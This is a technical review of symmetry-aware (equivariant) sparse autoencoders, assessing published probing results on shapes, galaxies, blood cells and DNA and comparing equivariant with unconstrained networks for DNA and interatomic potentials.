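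The tied design is less accurate when the model treats the strands differently. Suppose the model's real direction for TTATCT has a cosine of r with Md, and both strands are equally common. If d stays accurate for AGATAA, the dictionary misses 1 − r² of the variance for TTATCT. At r = 0.9 that is 19 per cent on one strand, or 9.5 per cent on average. If M preserves angles, training can reduce the average to (1 − r)/2, or 5 per cent, by moving d to a compromise between the two strands. This leaves a small error on both strands, which is easier to overlook than a large error on one. To detect the asymmetry, one can give each motif a free second direction after training and measure how far that direction moves from Md.

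### Choosing the canonical input

Artificial images have an obvious canonical version, because their creator drew them upright, but photographs of galaxies do not. If a researcher treats each photograph's stored orientation as canonical, two similar galaxies may have canonical versions a quarter turn apart. The SAE then has to map nearly the same activations to two different targets.

The same happens with DNA if the canonical strand is the one printed in a reference genome. Some GATA1 sites appear as AGATAA on that strand and others as TTATCT. Unless the surrounding sequence shows which version is the target, the output that minimises the squared error is the average of the two directions. If the directions are at right angles, this average misses half the variance.

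A fixed rule for choosing a strand, such as taking whichever comes first alphabetically, doesn't necessarily help. CAGATAAC comes before its reverse complement, GTTATCTG, so the canonical version contains AGATAA. But TAGATAAC comes after its reverse complement, GTTATCTA, so the canonical version contains TTATCT. Changing one letter next to the motif flips it, so both versions appear among the canonical inputs.

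Erdogan and Lucic tested a milder form of this problem on artificial features with orbits of size four, choosing the canonical versions at random in each of five runs. Across the three losses and several dictionary sizes, the average cosine between learned and true directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.88. They report slightly worse performance and more variation between runs than with fixed canonical versions. They attribute this to random choices making the canonical directions of different features less perpendicular, and so harder to separate. The test doesn't cover canonical versions that vary between examples of the same pattern, as they could for galaxies and DNA.

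No choice of canonical input works for parts that turn independently. If one photograph contains two upright coins and another contains one upright and one sideways, no rotation of a whole image makes the two photographs match. An equivariant SAE would still need separate latents for the sideways coin. The sparse code of Shewmake and colleagues avoids this problem because it gives every copy its own activation, and turning one coin changes only the activations for that coin.

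## Do symmetry-aware dictionaries find better features?

Equivariant SAEs have latents that don't depend on an image's orientation, and they use a fitted matrix M to restore it. They have done better than ordinary SAEs when a probe can use only a few latents. But the largest reported gains probably come from giving the probe the angle by which the researchers had rotated each image. The other gains are smaller and shrink as the probe uses more latents.

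All these results come from Erdogan and Lucic, who tested the design on artificial features, drawings of simple shapes, and images of galaxies and blood cells. They compared it with ordinary TopK SAEs, wider TopK SAEs with four times as many latents for 90-degree rotations, and Archetypal SAEs. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) introduced the latter method, which keeps every dictionary direction close to a weighted average of real activation vectors so that dictionaries vary less between training runs. In one example, an Archetypal SAE separated a rabbit's ears, face, body and paws more cleanly than an ordinary TopK SAE did. Archetypal SAEs aren't designed for symmetry and can still learn a separate latent for each orientation.

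### Artificial features

The toy model uses 8 to 32 known features to generate vectors of 16 numbers. Each feature has an orbit of 4, 8, 16 or 32 directions. With 32 features and orbits of 32, an ordinary dictionary would need 1,024 latents, one for each direction.

Erdogan and Lucic used three scores. To measure recovery, they paired learned directions with true ones and averaged their cosine similarities. To measure detection, they trained a probe to detect a feature from the one or four latents whose activations differed most between inputs with and without that feature. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases found. A perfect probe has an F1 of 1. The third score was the reconstruction error.

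Equivariant SAEs recovered and detected features better than the baselines, which here included group crosscoders. The advantage was largest when the probe used a single latent. But the equivariant SAEs had worse reconstructions.

The features' known symmetry favours the method here, but one latent was often not enough to detect a feature. In the runs with orbits of four and randomly chosen canonical versions, the F1 score from one latent was 0.61 to 0.68 with 8 features, but only 0.29 to 0.45 with 32. Recovery in these runs was 0.73 to 0.88, compared with about 0.5 for the closest of 32 random directions in 16 dimensions.

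### Shapes

The second experiment used drawings of 64 × 64 pixels, each with one of eight shapes in every quadrant. Rotating a drawing by multiples of 90 degrees gives six of the shapes four orientations and the other two shapes two. Erdogan and Lucic defined 180 yes-or-no tasks:

- 8 on presence, such as whether the drawing contains an arrow anywhere
- 28 on orientation, such as whether it contains an arrow pointing left
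- 32 on position, such as whether there is an arrow in the top right quadrant
- 112 on position and orientation together

They trained SAEs on a small convolutional network, a small fully connected network and a vision transformer. For each task, they chose the latents whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, and rebuilt the activations from those latents alone. They then used an ensemble of decision trees to classify each example as positive or negative from its rebuilt activations.

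The table gives F1 scores for 90-degree rotations with eight active latents, averaged over the three models and three random seeds. The equivariant column is for the version trained with the latent-invariance loss.

| Task | Latents used | Ordinary | Ordinary, wide | Archetypal | Equivariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 1 | 0.343 | 0.331 | 0.357 | 0.465 |
| Orientation | 1 | 0.081 | 0.094 | 0.071 | 0.465 |
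| Position | 1 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.083 |
| Position and orientation | 1 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.094 |
| Presence | 16 | 0.824 | 0.829 | 0.759 | 0.868 |
| Orientation | 16 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.700 | 0.889 |
| Position | 16 | 0.629 | 0.609 | 0.437 | 0.659 |
| Position and orientation | 16 | 0.689 | 0.662 | 0.517 | 0.731 |

The equivariant SAE scores highest in every row, with its largest lead on orientation. The baselines' scores are very low partly because the metric is F1. Only about one drawing in ten contains a given shape in a given orientation, so a probe with weak evidence will almost always predict that it is absent, which gives an F1 score near zero.

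The one clear exception in the results for rotations and flips together is position with 16 latents, where the wide ordinary SAE scored 0.639 and the three versions of the equivariant SAE scored between 0.582 and 0.599. An ordinary dictionary can therefore match an equivariant one when it has room for the copies and the probe can use enough of them. The wide Archetypal SAE scored only 0.457 on presence in the same setting, compared with 0.849 for the wide ordinary SAE. It may have trained badly, so outscoring it is weak evidence for the equivariant SAE.

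### What the known rotation contributes

The probes for the shapes received reconstructions that M had already transformed. If the selected latent is zᵢ, with direction dᵢ, the rebuilt vector is

x̂ = Mᵖ(b + zᵢdᵢ)

where b is the decoder's offset and p is the number of quarter turns the researchers applied to the drawing. Even when the latent is silent, the vector is Mᵖb, which usually differs for each value of p. A decision tree can easily learn to recognise these values. The ordinary SAE's vector is b + zᵢdᵢ, which depends on the latent's activation and nothing else.

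In this dataset, p gives away the orientation. The shapes get their orientations from the rotation of the whole drawing, so a drawing contains an arrow pointing left exactly when it contains an arrow and p has the right value. Presence tasks have about 42 per cent positive examples. A rule that answered yes to every drawing with the right p, without looking at the shapes at all, would therefore score about 0.59 on orientation. That is higher than the equivariant SAE's 0.465 from one latent. (The reported probes probably didn't find this rule because they answer yes only when that is more likely than not.)

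We can also predict how a probe should perform if it has access to p. It can reject every drawing with the wrong rotation, and for the rest the orientation task is the same as the presence task. Suppose that 160 of 400 drawings contain an arrow, and that a presence probe finds 80 of them, misses 80 and raises 40 false alarms. With TP for correct positive answers, FP for false alarms and FN for misses,

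F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN) = 160 ÷ 280 = 0.57

In the orientation task, only the 100 drawings with the right p matter, so the numbers become 20, 20 and 10, and F1 is still 0.57. For a shape with four orientations, a probe with access to p should score the same on both tasks.

The published scores fit this prediction closely. Across 30 combinations of loss, sparsity and number of latents for 90-degree rotations, the equivariant SAE's presence and orientation scores never differ by more than 0.035. The ordinary SAE's orientation score is 0.26 below its presence score with one latent and 0.02 below with 16. Presence and orientation scores should differ somewhat even with access to p, because the two averages give different weights to shapes with two and four orientations.

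In the first version of their work, from November 2025, Erdogan and Lucic reported another result that supports this explanation. When they trained probes on the equivariant SAE's latents instead of its reconstructions, the probes' scores fell on the tasks that depend on orientation or position, as expected if orientation enters only through Mᵖ.

The large gap on orientation is thus poor evidence that the dictionary contains better features. A fairer comparison would either give p to the baselines' probes as well or have the equivariant SAE estimate p for each drawing from the model's activations.

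Position is more complicated because rotating a drawing moves each shape to another quadrant. A latent for "arrow, top right in the canonical version" therefore indicates the actual quadrant only in combination with p. But p alone is useless, because every shape is equally likely to be in any quadrant whatever the rotation. The equivariant SAE must have learned something about the shapes and their canonical positions to score well, although it also uses p, which the baselines lack.

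### The gain on presence

The presence tasks give the fairest comparison because whether a drawing contains an arrow doesn't depend on p. The table shows the gap between the best equivariant version and the best baseline, with eight active latents.

| Latents used | Gap for rotations | Gap for rotations and flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.108 | 0.094 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.121 |
| 4 | 0.088 | 0.070 |
| 8 | 0.061 | 0.044 |
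| 16 | 0.043 | 0.012 |

Symmetry copies would produce these results. A perfect latent for arrows in one of four orientations responds to a quarter of the arrows and nothing else, for an F1 score of 0.4. Four such latents together would score 1, so the ordinary dictionary may contain much of the same information, spread over more latents. A dictionary with one latent for each pattern is easier to read, but the small gap at 16 latents suggests that the equivariant SAE has learned little that the ordinary one lacks. For rotations and flips, this gap is smaller than the reported uncertainty in either score.

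The choice of encoder also affects the results. In the first version of the work, the equivariant SAE had a hidden layer in its encoder, while most of the baselines had the usual linear encoder. An ordinary SAE with the same hidden layer did better than the linear ones, and when 32 latents were active, probes on its reconstructions did as well as probes on the equivariant SAE's. The revised experiments give every SAE a hidden layer, so the equivariant SAE no longer has this advantage.

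But the hidden layer in the shape experiments has only 128 units, while the two small networks have 256-dimensional activations. Even the wide SAEs have to compute every latent from those 128 units. This may hurt ordinary SAEs more, because they have to distinguish the orientations. A comparison with well-tuned linear SAEs of the kind most researchers use would help settle this.

### Galaxies and blood cells

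The tests on real images avoid the problem with p, because the probes use only the latents. The galaxy model is a convolutional network pretrained on a million galaxy images and then trained on 170,000 more. Erdogan and Lucic trained SAEs on its 256-dimensional middle layer, treating each location in the image as a separate input, and used the latents to sort galaxies into four classes. For blood cells they used DinoBloom, a vision transformer trained on more than 380,000 images of single cells, and sorted the cells into 18 types. These SAEs took one vector per image, from a token that summarises the whole image. The classes in each test are equally common, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time for galaxies and about 6 per cent for cells.

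None of these labels depends on orientation, so an equivariant SAE can discard it without removing information the probe needs. The remaining latents then no longer have to vary with orientation. If invariant latents classify galaxies better, that shows that invariance suits the task, which a researcher could have predicted from the labels, but not that the latents correspond more closely to what the model represents.

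An ordinary SAE can also provide invariant inputs to a probe if a researcher runs all four rotations of each galaxy through the model and averages each latent's activation over them. If a probe on these averages performed as well as one on the equivariant SAE's invariant features, the benefit would come from invariance rather than from the equivariant SAE's dictionary. A task that depends on orientation, such as estimating the angle of a galaxy's longest axis, would test the opposite case, where invariant inputs lack information the probe needs.

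The tests with randomly chosen canonical versions cover only the toy model, so they don't show how much that choice matters for galaxies.

Probes on the model's raw activations often did better than probes on any of the SAEs. In the first version of the shape experiments, Erdogan and Lucic treated the raw activations as an upper limit, though the equivariant latents matched or exceeded them on presence in some settings. The strong results from raw activations are a reason to skip the SAE if the goal is only to classify galaxies. The dictionary may still be useful for understanding the model, but classification scores aren't the most relevant measure for that purpose.

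### How reliable are probing scores?

Language-model researchers have tested SAE probing much more thoroughly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with five standard methods on 113 classification datasets, choosing latents in the way that Erdogan and Lucic adopted. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its accuracy on new data. When they added SAE probes to the standard methods, they picked the probes for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no consistent benefit when examples were few, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. An SAE can therefore outperform another SAE without outperforming standard methods.

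Kantamneni and colleagues also tested probes on data unlike their training data, such as text in another language, and found that SAE probes often generalised worse than ordinary ones. A promising variation for symmetry would be to train every probe on upright images only and test it on rotated ones. A probe on raw activations might fail on orientations missing from its training data, whereas one on invariant latents should keep working. This would measure a practical benefit that the current experiments can't show, since the benefit comes from the SAE's earlier training on rotated images.

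*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines how well common scores measure SAE quality. Part of the audit used artificial activations with known features, so Chanin could check the scores against them. Probing was among the better measures, but the best number of latents to use depended on the question. The table gives the rank correlation between SAEs' probing scores and how well their directions matched the true ones.

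| What the probe has to detect | 1 latent | 4 latents | 16 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| A combination of two or three features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |

An ordinary dictionary with symmetry copies represents "an arrow in any orientation" as a combination of up to four features. The second row is therefore the closer match to the presence tasks, which is a reason to use the comparison with 16 latents, where the equivariant SAE's lead is smallest. The analogy isn't exact, because Chanin's combinations didn't involve a symmetry.

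The audit also found that probing can't reliably rank similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three seeds each. On the standard probing test with one latent, a different variant scored best for each seed. A version with 113 datasets was much more stable, but it still had trouble separating variants of the same design. In the shape experiments, the three equivariant losses usually score within a few hundredths of each other, and the best one changes from row to row. Three seeds are too few to choose between them, but enough to establish the gap of 0.1 on presence from one latent, which is about five times the reported uncertainty.

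A high probing score may not require learned directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares fully trained SAEs on language models with SAEs that had some parts kept at or near their random starting values during training. The restricted SAEs scored 0.69 on probing, against 0.72 for the fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on automatic labelling, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's knowledge.

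The same control would be useful for equivariant SAEs. If an equivariant SAE with a frozen, random decoder scored nearly as well on presence as a fully trained one, the score would mainly reflect the encoder's ability to ignore orientation, and the dictionary directions that people interpret would have contributed little.

### Better reconstruction, worse features

In the toy model, the equivariant SAEs found better features despite reconstructing the data less accurately. This agrees with other evidence that reconstruction accuracy is a poor guide to a dictionary's quality.

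In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 known features, with realistic correlations and hierarchies, and trained several types of SAE with 4,096 latents. Matching pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the best reconstruction, but their latents were among the worst matches for the true features. The latents that best matched the true features came from Matryoshka SAEs, which have to reconstruct the data from the first part of the dictionary alone as well as from the whole. Their reconstruction was poor.

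When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features overlap more, the matching pursuit SAE's reconstruction improved while its latents became worse. They concluded that a more powerful encoder can exploit accidental overlaps between features instead of learning the features. The hidden layer in an equivariant SAE also makes its encoder more powerful. This encoder works differently from matching pursuit, so the result may not carry over, but it is a reason to check the equivariant SAE's latents directly.

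The amount of data for each feature matters too. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on 3,200 artificial features whose frequencies varied widely. All four types of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them among the most common. TopK recovered 43 per cent. This suggests that symmetry-aware dictionaries have an advantage in learning rare features. A latent that covers four orientations is active four times as often as a latent for one, so a rare pattern might become common enough to learn. The shape tasks can't reveal this advantage because each of the eight shapes appears in about 42 per cent of drawings.

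How well a dictionary reconstructs activations also doesn't predict whether it can be used to control a model. In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied AION-1, a model that takes in galaxy images and a map of where the survey detected objects. Moving the map by 25 pixels without changing the image cut the model's estimate of a galaxy's brightness by 79 per cent. Kendiukhov then tried to correct the estimate by adding directions from 15 SAE dictionaries to the model's activations.

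The repairs recovered between 26 and 75 per cent of the loss. The dictionary with the lowest reconstruction error recovered 53.5 per cent, while the one that recovered the most had nearly three times that error. Adding the difference between the average activations for correct and displaced maps recovered 64 per cent, more than 13 of the 15 dictionaries did. Changing only the random seed changed the result by up to 18 percentage points.

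These studies support Erdogan and Lucic's view that a dictionary with worse reconstruction can have more useful latents. But an equivariant SAE's error can include asymmetries that the model uses, so poor reconstruction isn't itself a sign of quality. Kendiukhov's approach could help check for these asymmetries. One could add a latent's direction to the activations for an upright image, add the direction transformed by M to those for a rotated image, and test whether the model's output changes in the corresponding way.

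### Replications and other scientific models

No other group appears to have replicated these experiments. No SAE from 2026 seems to build in a known symmetry of proteins, molecules or physical systems, although researchers are applying SAEs to models of all three.

*PairSAE* (Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows where such a symmetry could matter. It interprets Boltz-2, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. Boltz-2 keeps one vector for each unit of the input, such as an amino acid, and another for each pair of units. PairSAE reconstructs the vector for units i and j as

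ẑᵢⱼ = Rhᵢ + Chⱼ + b

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the two units' latent activations, and R and C are separate decoders for the first and second member of the pair. With 29 per cent of the protein annotations in its test set, at least one latent reached an F1 score of 0.5 or more.

The distance between amino acids 5 and 40 doesn't depend on their order, so swapping them is a symmetry for this property. PairSAE doesn't require a latent's directions in R and C to match. Forcing R and C to be equal would erase relations that depend on order, such as which of two amino acids comes first in the chain. Comparing each latent's two directions would show which latents treat a pair the same in either order, without building the symmetry into the model.

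## What has building symmetry into neural networks achieved?

Equivariant SAEs are new, but researchers have built symmetries into predictive networks for much longer. These networks usually learn more from limited data than ordinary networks do. But an ordinary network often comes close if it trains on transformed copies of the data, or if researchers average its predictions over transformed versions of each input.

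### Does the benefit last as networks grow?

Many researchers expect built-in symmetry to matter less as data and computing power grow, because a large network can learn the symmetry from the data. *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) tests this on simulated scenes in which 3 to 10 rigid objects fall and collide. The network receives triangle meshes of the objects' surfaces at two moments and predicts where every corner will be a moment later. If we rotate, shift or mirror the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, the correct answer changes in the same way, so the symmetry is exact.

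They compared an ordinary transformer with the Geometric Algebra Transformer, which has a similar structure but allows only operations that respect the symmetry. It stores part of its activations as sets of 16 numbers that can represent points, directions and rotations. Both networks treated each triangle as a token and moved each object as a rigid whole. The ordinary transformer was therefore also partly tailored to the problem, and the two differed mainly in whether they were built to respect the symmetry.

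Brehmer and colleagues trained both types with budgets of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, trying several combinations of model size and training length at each budget. They then fitted a curve for the lowest loss L that each type could reach with C operations:

ordinary: L = 1.03 ÷ C^0.268

equivariant: L = 0.14 ÷ C^0.236

| Operations | Ordinary | Equivariant | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 0.000053 | 0.000023 | 2.3 |
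| 10¹⁷ | 0.000029 | 0.000014 | 2.1 |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.000015 | 0.000008 | 2.0 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.000008 | 0.000005 | 1.8 |

The ratio seems to shrink, but the two exponents are uncertain enough that it could be constant. By these formulas, an ordinary transformer would need about 12 times as many operations to match the equivariant one that uses 10¹⁸.

Brehmer and colleagues calculated the number of operations from the size of the model and the amount of training. They didn't use running time, so the 12-fold difference in operations doesn't translate directly into training time. The equivariant model splits its work into many small steps, which graphics processors handle less efficiently. For the same number of operations, it could take up to ten times as long to train, which would cancel most of its advantage. Better software could narrow this gap, so the result describes what equivariant models could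 achieve once their software is optimised.

In a second experiment, they fixed the compute budget at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the amount of distinct training data from 2 million to 200 billion tokens. The equivariant model's lead over the ordinary transformer grew as the data shrank. They then trained the transformer with augmentation, randomly transforming each example every time it appeared. After thousands of passes through a small dataset, the augmented transformer did as well as the equivariant model. When there was enough data to use each example only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant model stayed ahead. So augmentation can make up for missing data, but it didn't remove the equivariant model's advantage in compute.

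The study covers one task and two types of network. Its largest compute budget was about a millionth of those used for the largest language models at the time, so it doesn't show whether the advantage continues at that scale.

### Sharing weights between DNA strands

A neural network for DNA can share weights between the two strands. For example, it can learn a filter for AGATAA and reverse complement it to get the filter for TTATCT. Sharing weights this way halves the number of filters the network has to learn.

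Mallet and Vert show that sharing weights is one of several ways to make a layer equivariant. Reverse complementing the input reverses the positions in an equivariant layer and multiplies the channels by some matrix P. Doing this twice restores the original, so P² is the identity, and we can choose the channels so that each one either keeps its value or changes sign. Sharing weights gives equal numbers of both kinds, because if two channels u and v swap, u + v stays the same and u − v changes sign. A layer with three times as many unchanged channels as sign-changing ones can also be equivariant.

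For a convolutional layer, let W(i) be the matrix of weights that connects the input channels at offset i to the output channels. The layer is equivariant if

W(−i) = P_out W(i) P_in

so the weights on one side of the filter determine those on the other. A filter between two unchanged channels, for example, must be the same when read backwards. ReLU restricts the choice further. As with mirrored image filters, it can't handle a channel that changes sign, but it works with pairs that swap.

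The alternative to sharing weights is to run an ordinary network on each of the two DNA strands and average its predictions. Zhou and colleagues found that, for networks trained on labelled data, averaging often did better than sharing weights.

Schiff and colleagues made the same comparison with their two versions of Caduceus, which train first on filling in missing letters of the human genome and then on labelled tasks. On eight DNA classification tasks, they also tested a version with neither shared weights nor averaging, although its initial training included both strands.

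| | Neither | Averaging | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy on the eight tasks | 0.862 | 0.866 | 0.869 |
| Mean without the mouse task | 0.875 | 0.882 | 0.880 |
| Tasks with the best score | 0 | 5 | 3 |

The differences are small, and the ranking of the two symmetric versions depends on a single task, identifying mouse enhancers, where scores varied a lot between runs. Averaging beat shared weights on 16 of a further 18 tasks. Unstable training may explain some of this, because on one splice-site task the scores for shared weights varied by 0.29 between runs, compared with 0.025 for averaging.

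Models with shared weights were better at filling in missing letters during the initial training. They were also better at predicting which mutations affect the activity of a distant gene, beating a Nucleotide Transformer with more than ten times as many parameters. These predictions came from a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, with the model itself left unchanged. Sharing weights may therefore improve the activations more than the labelled tasks suggest.

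### Training for agreement

*Reverse–Complement Consistency for DNA Language Models* describes a way to encourage symmetry in an existing model. While the model trains on a labelled task, the method adds a penalty for disagreement between the two strands:

loss = error on the label + λ × disagreement between the two predictions

The paper compares this with augmentation and averaging on 18 classification tasks in four groups. The table gives the Matthews correlation (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), averaged over the four groups, and the share of sequences whose predicted class changes when the model is given the other strand.

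| Model | Agreement penalty | Augmentation | Averaging | Changed, penalty | Changed, augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleotide Transformer | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 9.0% | 9.8% |
| HyenaDNA | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 10.5% | 10.7% |
| DNABERT-2 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 11.3% | 10.8% |

The penalty gave more accurate predictions than augmentation for every model and group of tasks. But it reduced the share of changed predictions in only 6 of the 12 comparisons, which doesn't support the paper's claim of a dramatic reduction. On a separate test of predicting gene expression, the Nucleotide Transformer explained 49 per cent of the variance with the penalty and 44 per cent with augmentation, but its predictions for the two strands differed more with the penalty.

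The gain in accuracy therefore probably doesn't come mainly from better symmetry. The penalty may instead help by reducing overfitting. The paper also chose λ separately for each task, so this method had a setting to tune that the others lacked. Averaging was also at a disadvantage because its model hadn't trained on both strands of the labelled data, whereas Schiff and colleagues trained on both before averaging.

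A review by Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, warns that comparisons between architectures in this field rarely have a clear winner, and that differences often reflect how carefully each model was tuned. The DNA results fit this description, since accounting for the second strand usually helps a little but the choice of method matters less.

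### The dispute over molecules

The strongest disagreement is about interatomic potentials, models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one. They replace much slower quantum-mechanical calculations. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces on its atoms with it.

Equivariant potentials build in rotational symmetry by sorting their activations by angular order. An activation of order 0 is a number that doesn't change under rotation, one of order 1 rotates like an arrow, and those of higher order describe finer directional patterns. The network combines activations using rules from quantum mechanics that determine how each product rotates. Unconstrained potentials learn the symmetry from rotated examples instead.

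AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's 2024 successor to its protein-structure model AlphaFold 2, made the unconstrained approach prominent. Brehmer and colleagues cite it as one of several influential models whose designers found no benefit in an equivariant architecture and chose data augmentation instead.

Besides augmentation, an extra loss term can teach a model the symmetry. In *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*, Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer together with a small helper network. Given a rotation and the transformer's activations for a molecule, the helper predicts the activations for the rotated molecule. Including this prediction's error in the loss encourages the transformer to represent rotations in a predictable way. The helper has the same role as the matrix M in an equivariant SAE, but it can be non-linear, and the transformer adapts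 to it during training.

With a million training molecules, the new method's average force error was 255 meV/Å, compared with 600 for the same transformer with augmentation. With four million, the two methods had similar energy errors, though the new method still predicted forces better. Longer training might narrow the gap, since these models made only five passes through the data and augmentation needed many more to catch up in the collision experiment. Elhag and colleagues report that larger versions with more training performed comparably to leading equivariant models.

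*Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case for unconstrained models. Its Point-Edge Transformer (PET) applies attention to the links between neighbouring atoms and trains on rotated copies of the data. The paper compares PET with MACE, an equivariant model, on a quantity in gold crystals that has components up to order 6. Each model trained on one structure of 64 atoms and predicted the quantity for 99 others. To save computation, designers usually limit the orders that an equivariant model can represent. With this limit, MACE often predicted the higher-order components no better than a guess of zero. MACE succeeded without the limit, but the smallest PET model was 1.7 times faster than a MACE model of the same size.

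Comparisons on larger tasks are less evenly matched. A medium-small PET model predicted two electrical properties of molecules faster and more accurately than a published version of MACE, but MACE ran at higher numerical precision and without its accelerated software. The largest PET model predicted electron density better than NequIP-L, another equivariant model, using about a third as much computation per atom, and could process 14 times as many atoms at once on one graphics processor. But this PET model had trained on a better version of the target, which nobody had tried with NequIP-L. When both used the same version, PET needed extra training to reach comparable accuracy, and NequIP-L still did better on unfamiliar molecules.

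Equivariant models have also become much faster to train. In *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation*, Kavanagh, Tan and colleagues (2026) used better software to speed up training 5 to 10 times, which let them train on more than 100 million structures in 100 to 750 GPU-hours. Their largest NequIP model predicted the stability of new inorganic materials with an average error of 19.7 meV per atom, on par with the best models. Increasing the training data from about 10 million to 113 million structures reduced this error very little, which they attribute to the variety and quality of the data, particularly for transition-metal compounds.

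Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026) argue in *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* that the computation required is no longer a reason to give up exact symmetry. With the standard way of combining activations, doubling the highest angular order multiplies the computation by about 32. Newer exact methods reduce this factor to about 8, and in practice the running time often grows more slowly than that. Lysogorskiy and colleagues accept that unconstrained models may have other advantages, such as being easier to train.

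All three of these 2026 papers come from groups that develop the kind of model they defend. Their results show that both kinds can be accurate with large datasets, but they don't establish which is faster, because speed depends so much on software and numerical precision.

PET's predictions are also only approximately symmetric. The resulting error falls as the model grows, and averaging N separately trained models divides it by about √N. For most properties it is a minor part of the total error. The main exception is electron density, where the symmetry error for components of order 3 and 4 was at least half as large as the remaining error even in the largest model. Rotating a molecule could change its predicted dipole, a measure of how unevenly charge is distributed, by about half the model's usual error.

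### Predicting the world and describing a model

These results don't transfer directly to interpretability. A predictive network is judged by how well it predicts the world, where the symmetry holds, but a sparse autoencoder's dictionary has to describe a model that may have learned the symmetry only partly.

Suppose a DNA model predicts u for a sequence and v for its reverse complement, while the true value is the same for both. If we replace both predictions with their average, the mean squared error falls by

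(u − v)² ÷ 4

*Reverse–Complement Consistency for DNA Language Models* proves more generally that averaging can't increase the expected loss if the data and labels are symmetric and the loss is convex.

Now suppose we want to describe the model instead. The correct answers are then u and v themselves. If our description has to give the same value for both strands, the best it can do is again the average, and its mean squared error is

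(u − v)² ÷ 4

Averaging a model's predictions over symmetric inputs reduces their mean squared error against the truth by exactly the error it introduces as a description of the original model. For example, if the true value is 1 and the model predicts 0.9 and 0.5 for two such inputs, averaging gives 0.7 for both. This lowers the error against the truth from 0.13 to 0.09, but the averaged predictions describe the original model with an error of 0.04.

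The same argument applies to activations if M preserves lengths. Let u be the activation vector for the original input, and let v be the vector for the transformed input after we undo M. Any dictionary that reconstructs the original activation as r and the transformed one as Mr has a mean squared error of at least ‖u − v‖² ÷ 4 over the pair. More latents or more training can't reduce the error below that.

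How much this matters depends on the model. In the version of Caduceus with shared weights, u and v are always equal, so a symmetric dictionary loses nothing. With equivariant potentials, a researcher knows before training an SAE how each channel should behave under rotation. The largest NequIP model, for example, has 320 channels that don't change and 96 that rotate as vectors.

Models that rely on averaging or augmentation offer no such guarantee, and they may be less symmetric internally than their outputs suggest. The activations in PET's last layer contain many kinds of rotational behaviour that the prediction doesn't need, which the final linear step must filter out. When Abbott and colleagues refitted this step to suppress asymmetry, the symmetry error fell by only 2 to 11 per cent. They concluded that the remaining error came from the activations. The methods that often predict best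 can therefore produce the models that are hardest to describe with a symmetric dictionary.

### The case for building symmetry in

A symmetric dictionary needs fewer latents, but the reduction is smaller than symmetry can achieve in interatomic potentials. Lysogorskiy and colleagues give an example in which combining four activations of order 2 needs 625 coefficients without symmetry and five with it. In an SAE, symmetry reduces the number of latents by at most a factor equal to the size of the group, and by almost nothing if the model is already nearly invariant. Researchers can check how invariant the model is before choosing a design.

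Building in symmetry also makes a dictionary less ambiguous, because each latent is already matched with its copies. But symmetry is only one source of confusion. Nagai and colleagues note that feature splitting and absorption are also common, and a symmetric dictionary could still contain the resulting fragments, each with a matched copy. Even so, removing the confusion caused by symmetry would make the other sources easier to study.

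Data efficiency is a weaker argument for building symmetry into SAEs than into predictive networks. SAEs don't need labels, so researchers can run as many transformed inputs through the model as they like. Augmentation also closed the gap in data efficiency in the collision experiment, but only after many passes through a small dataset. When researchers can generate activations freely, compute is the limit, and the equivariant transformer kept its lead under that limit. A symmetric SAE might have a similar advantage, though nobody has measured how symmetric and ordinary SAEs compare as the training budget grows.

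### The case against

The most serious objection is that a symmetric dictionary can hide asymmetries we could use to understand the model. Abbott and colleagues used PET to predict how molecules absorb and scatter light. For one molecule, 2,3,5,6-tetrafluoroaniline, agreement with the reference spectrum ranged from 0.80 to 0.99 depending on how they rotated the molecule. In 105 of the 126 poorly predicted spectra of scattered light, the strong peak with the largest error was one of the three most sensitive to rotation, compared with 57 expected by chance.

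Averaging over rotations removed the asymmetry but noticeably improved only one of the poor spectra. Abbott and colleagues concluded that the asymmetry arose because the model hadn't learned those molecules well, probably because similar ones were rare in its training data. A dictionary that treated every rotation alike would remove this sign that the model had learned a molecule poorly.

The best reply is that the asymmetry ends up in the reconstruction error, where researchers can look for it. Before training any SAE, they can calculate ‖u − v‖² ÷ 4 for each input to see which inputs the model treats differently. They could also train a small ordinary SAE on what the symmetric one fails to reconstruct. But this only works if they examine the error, and people who use a published dictionary usually look at its latents instead.

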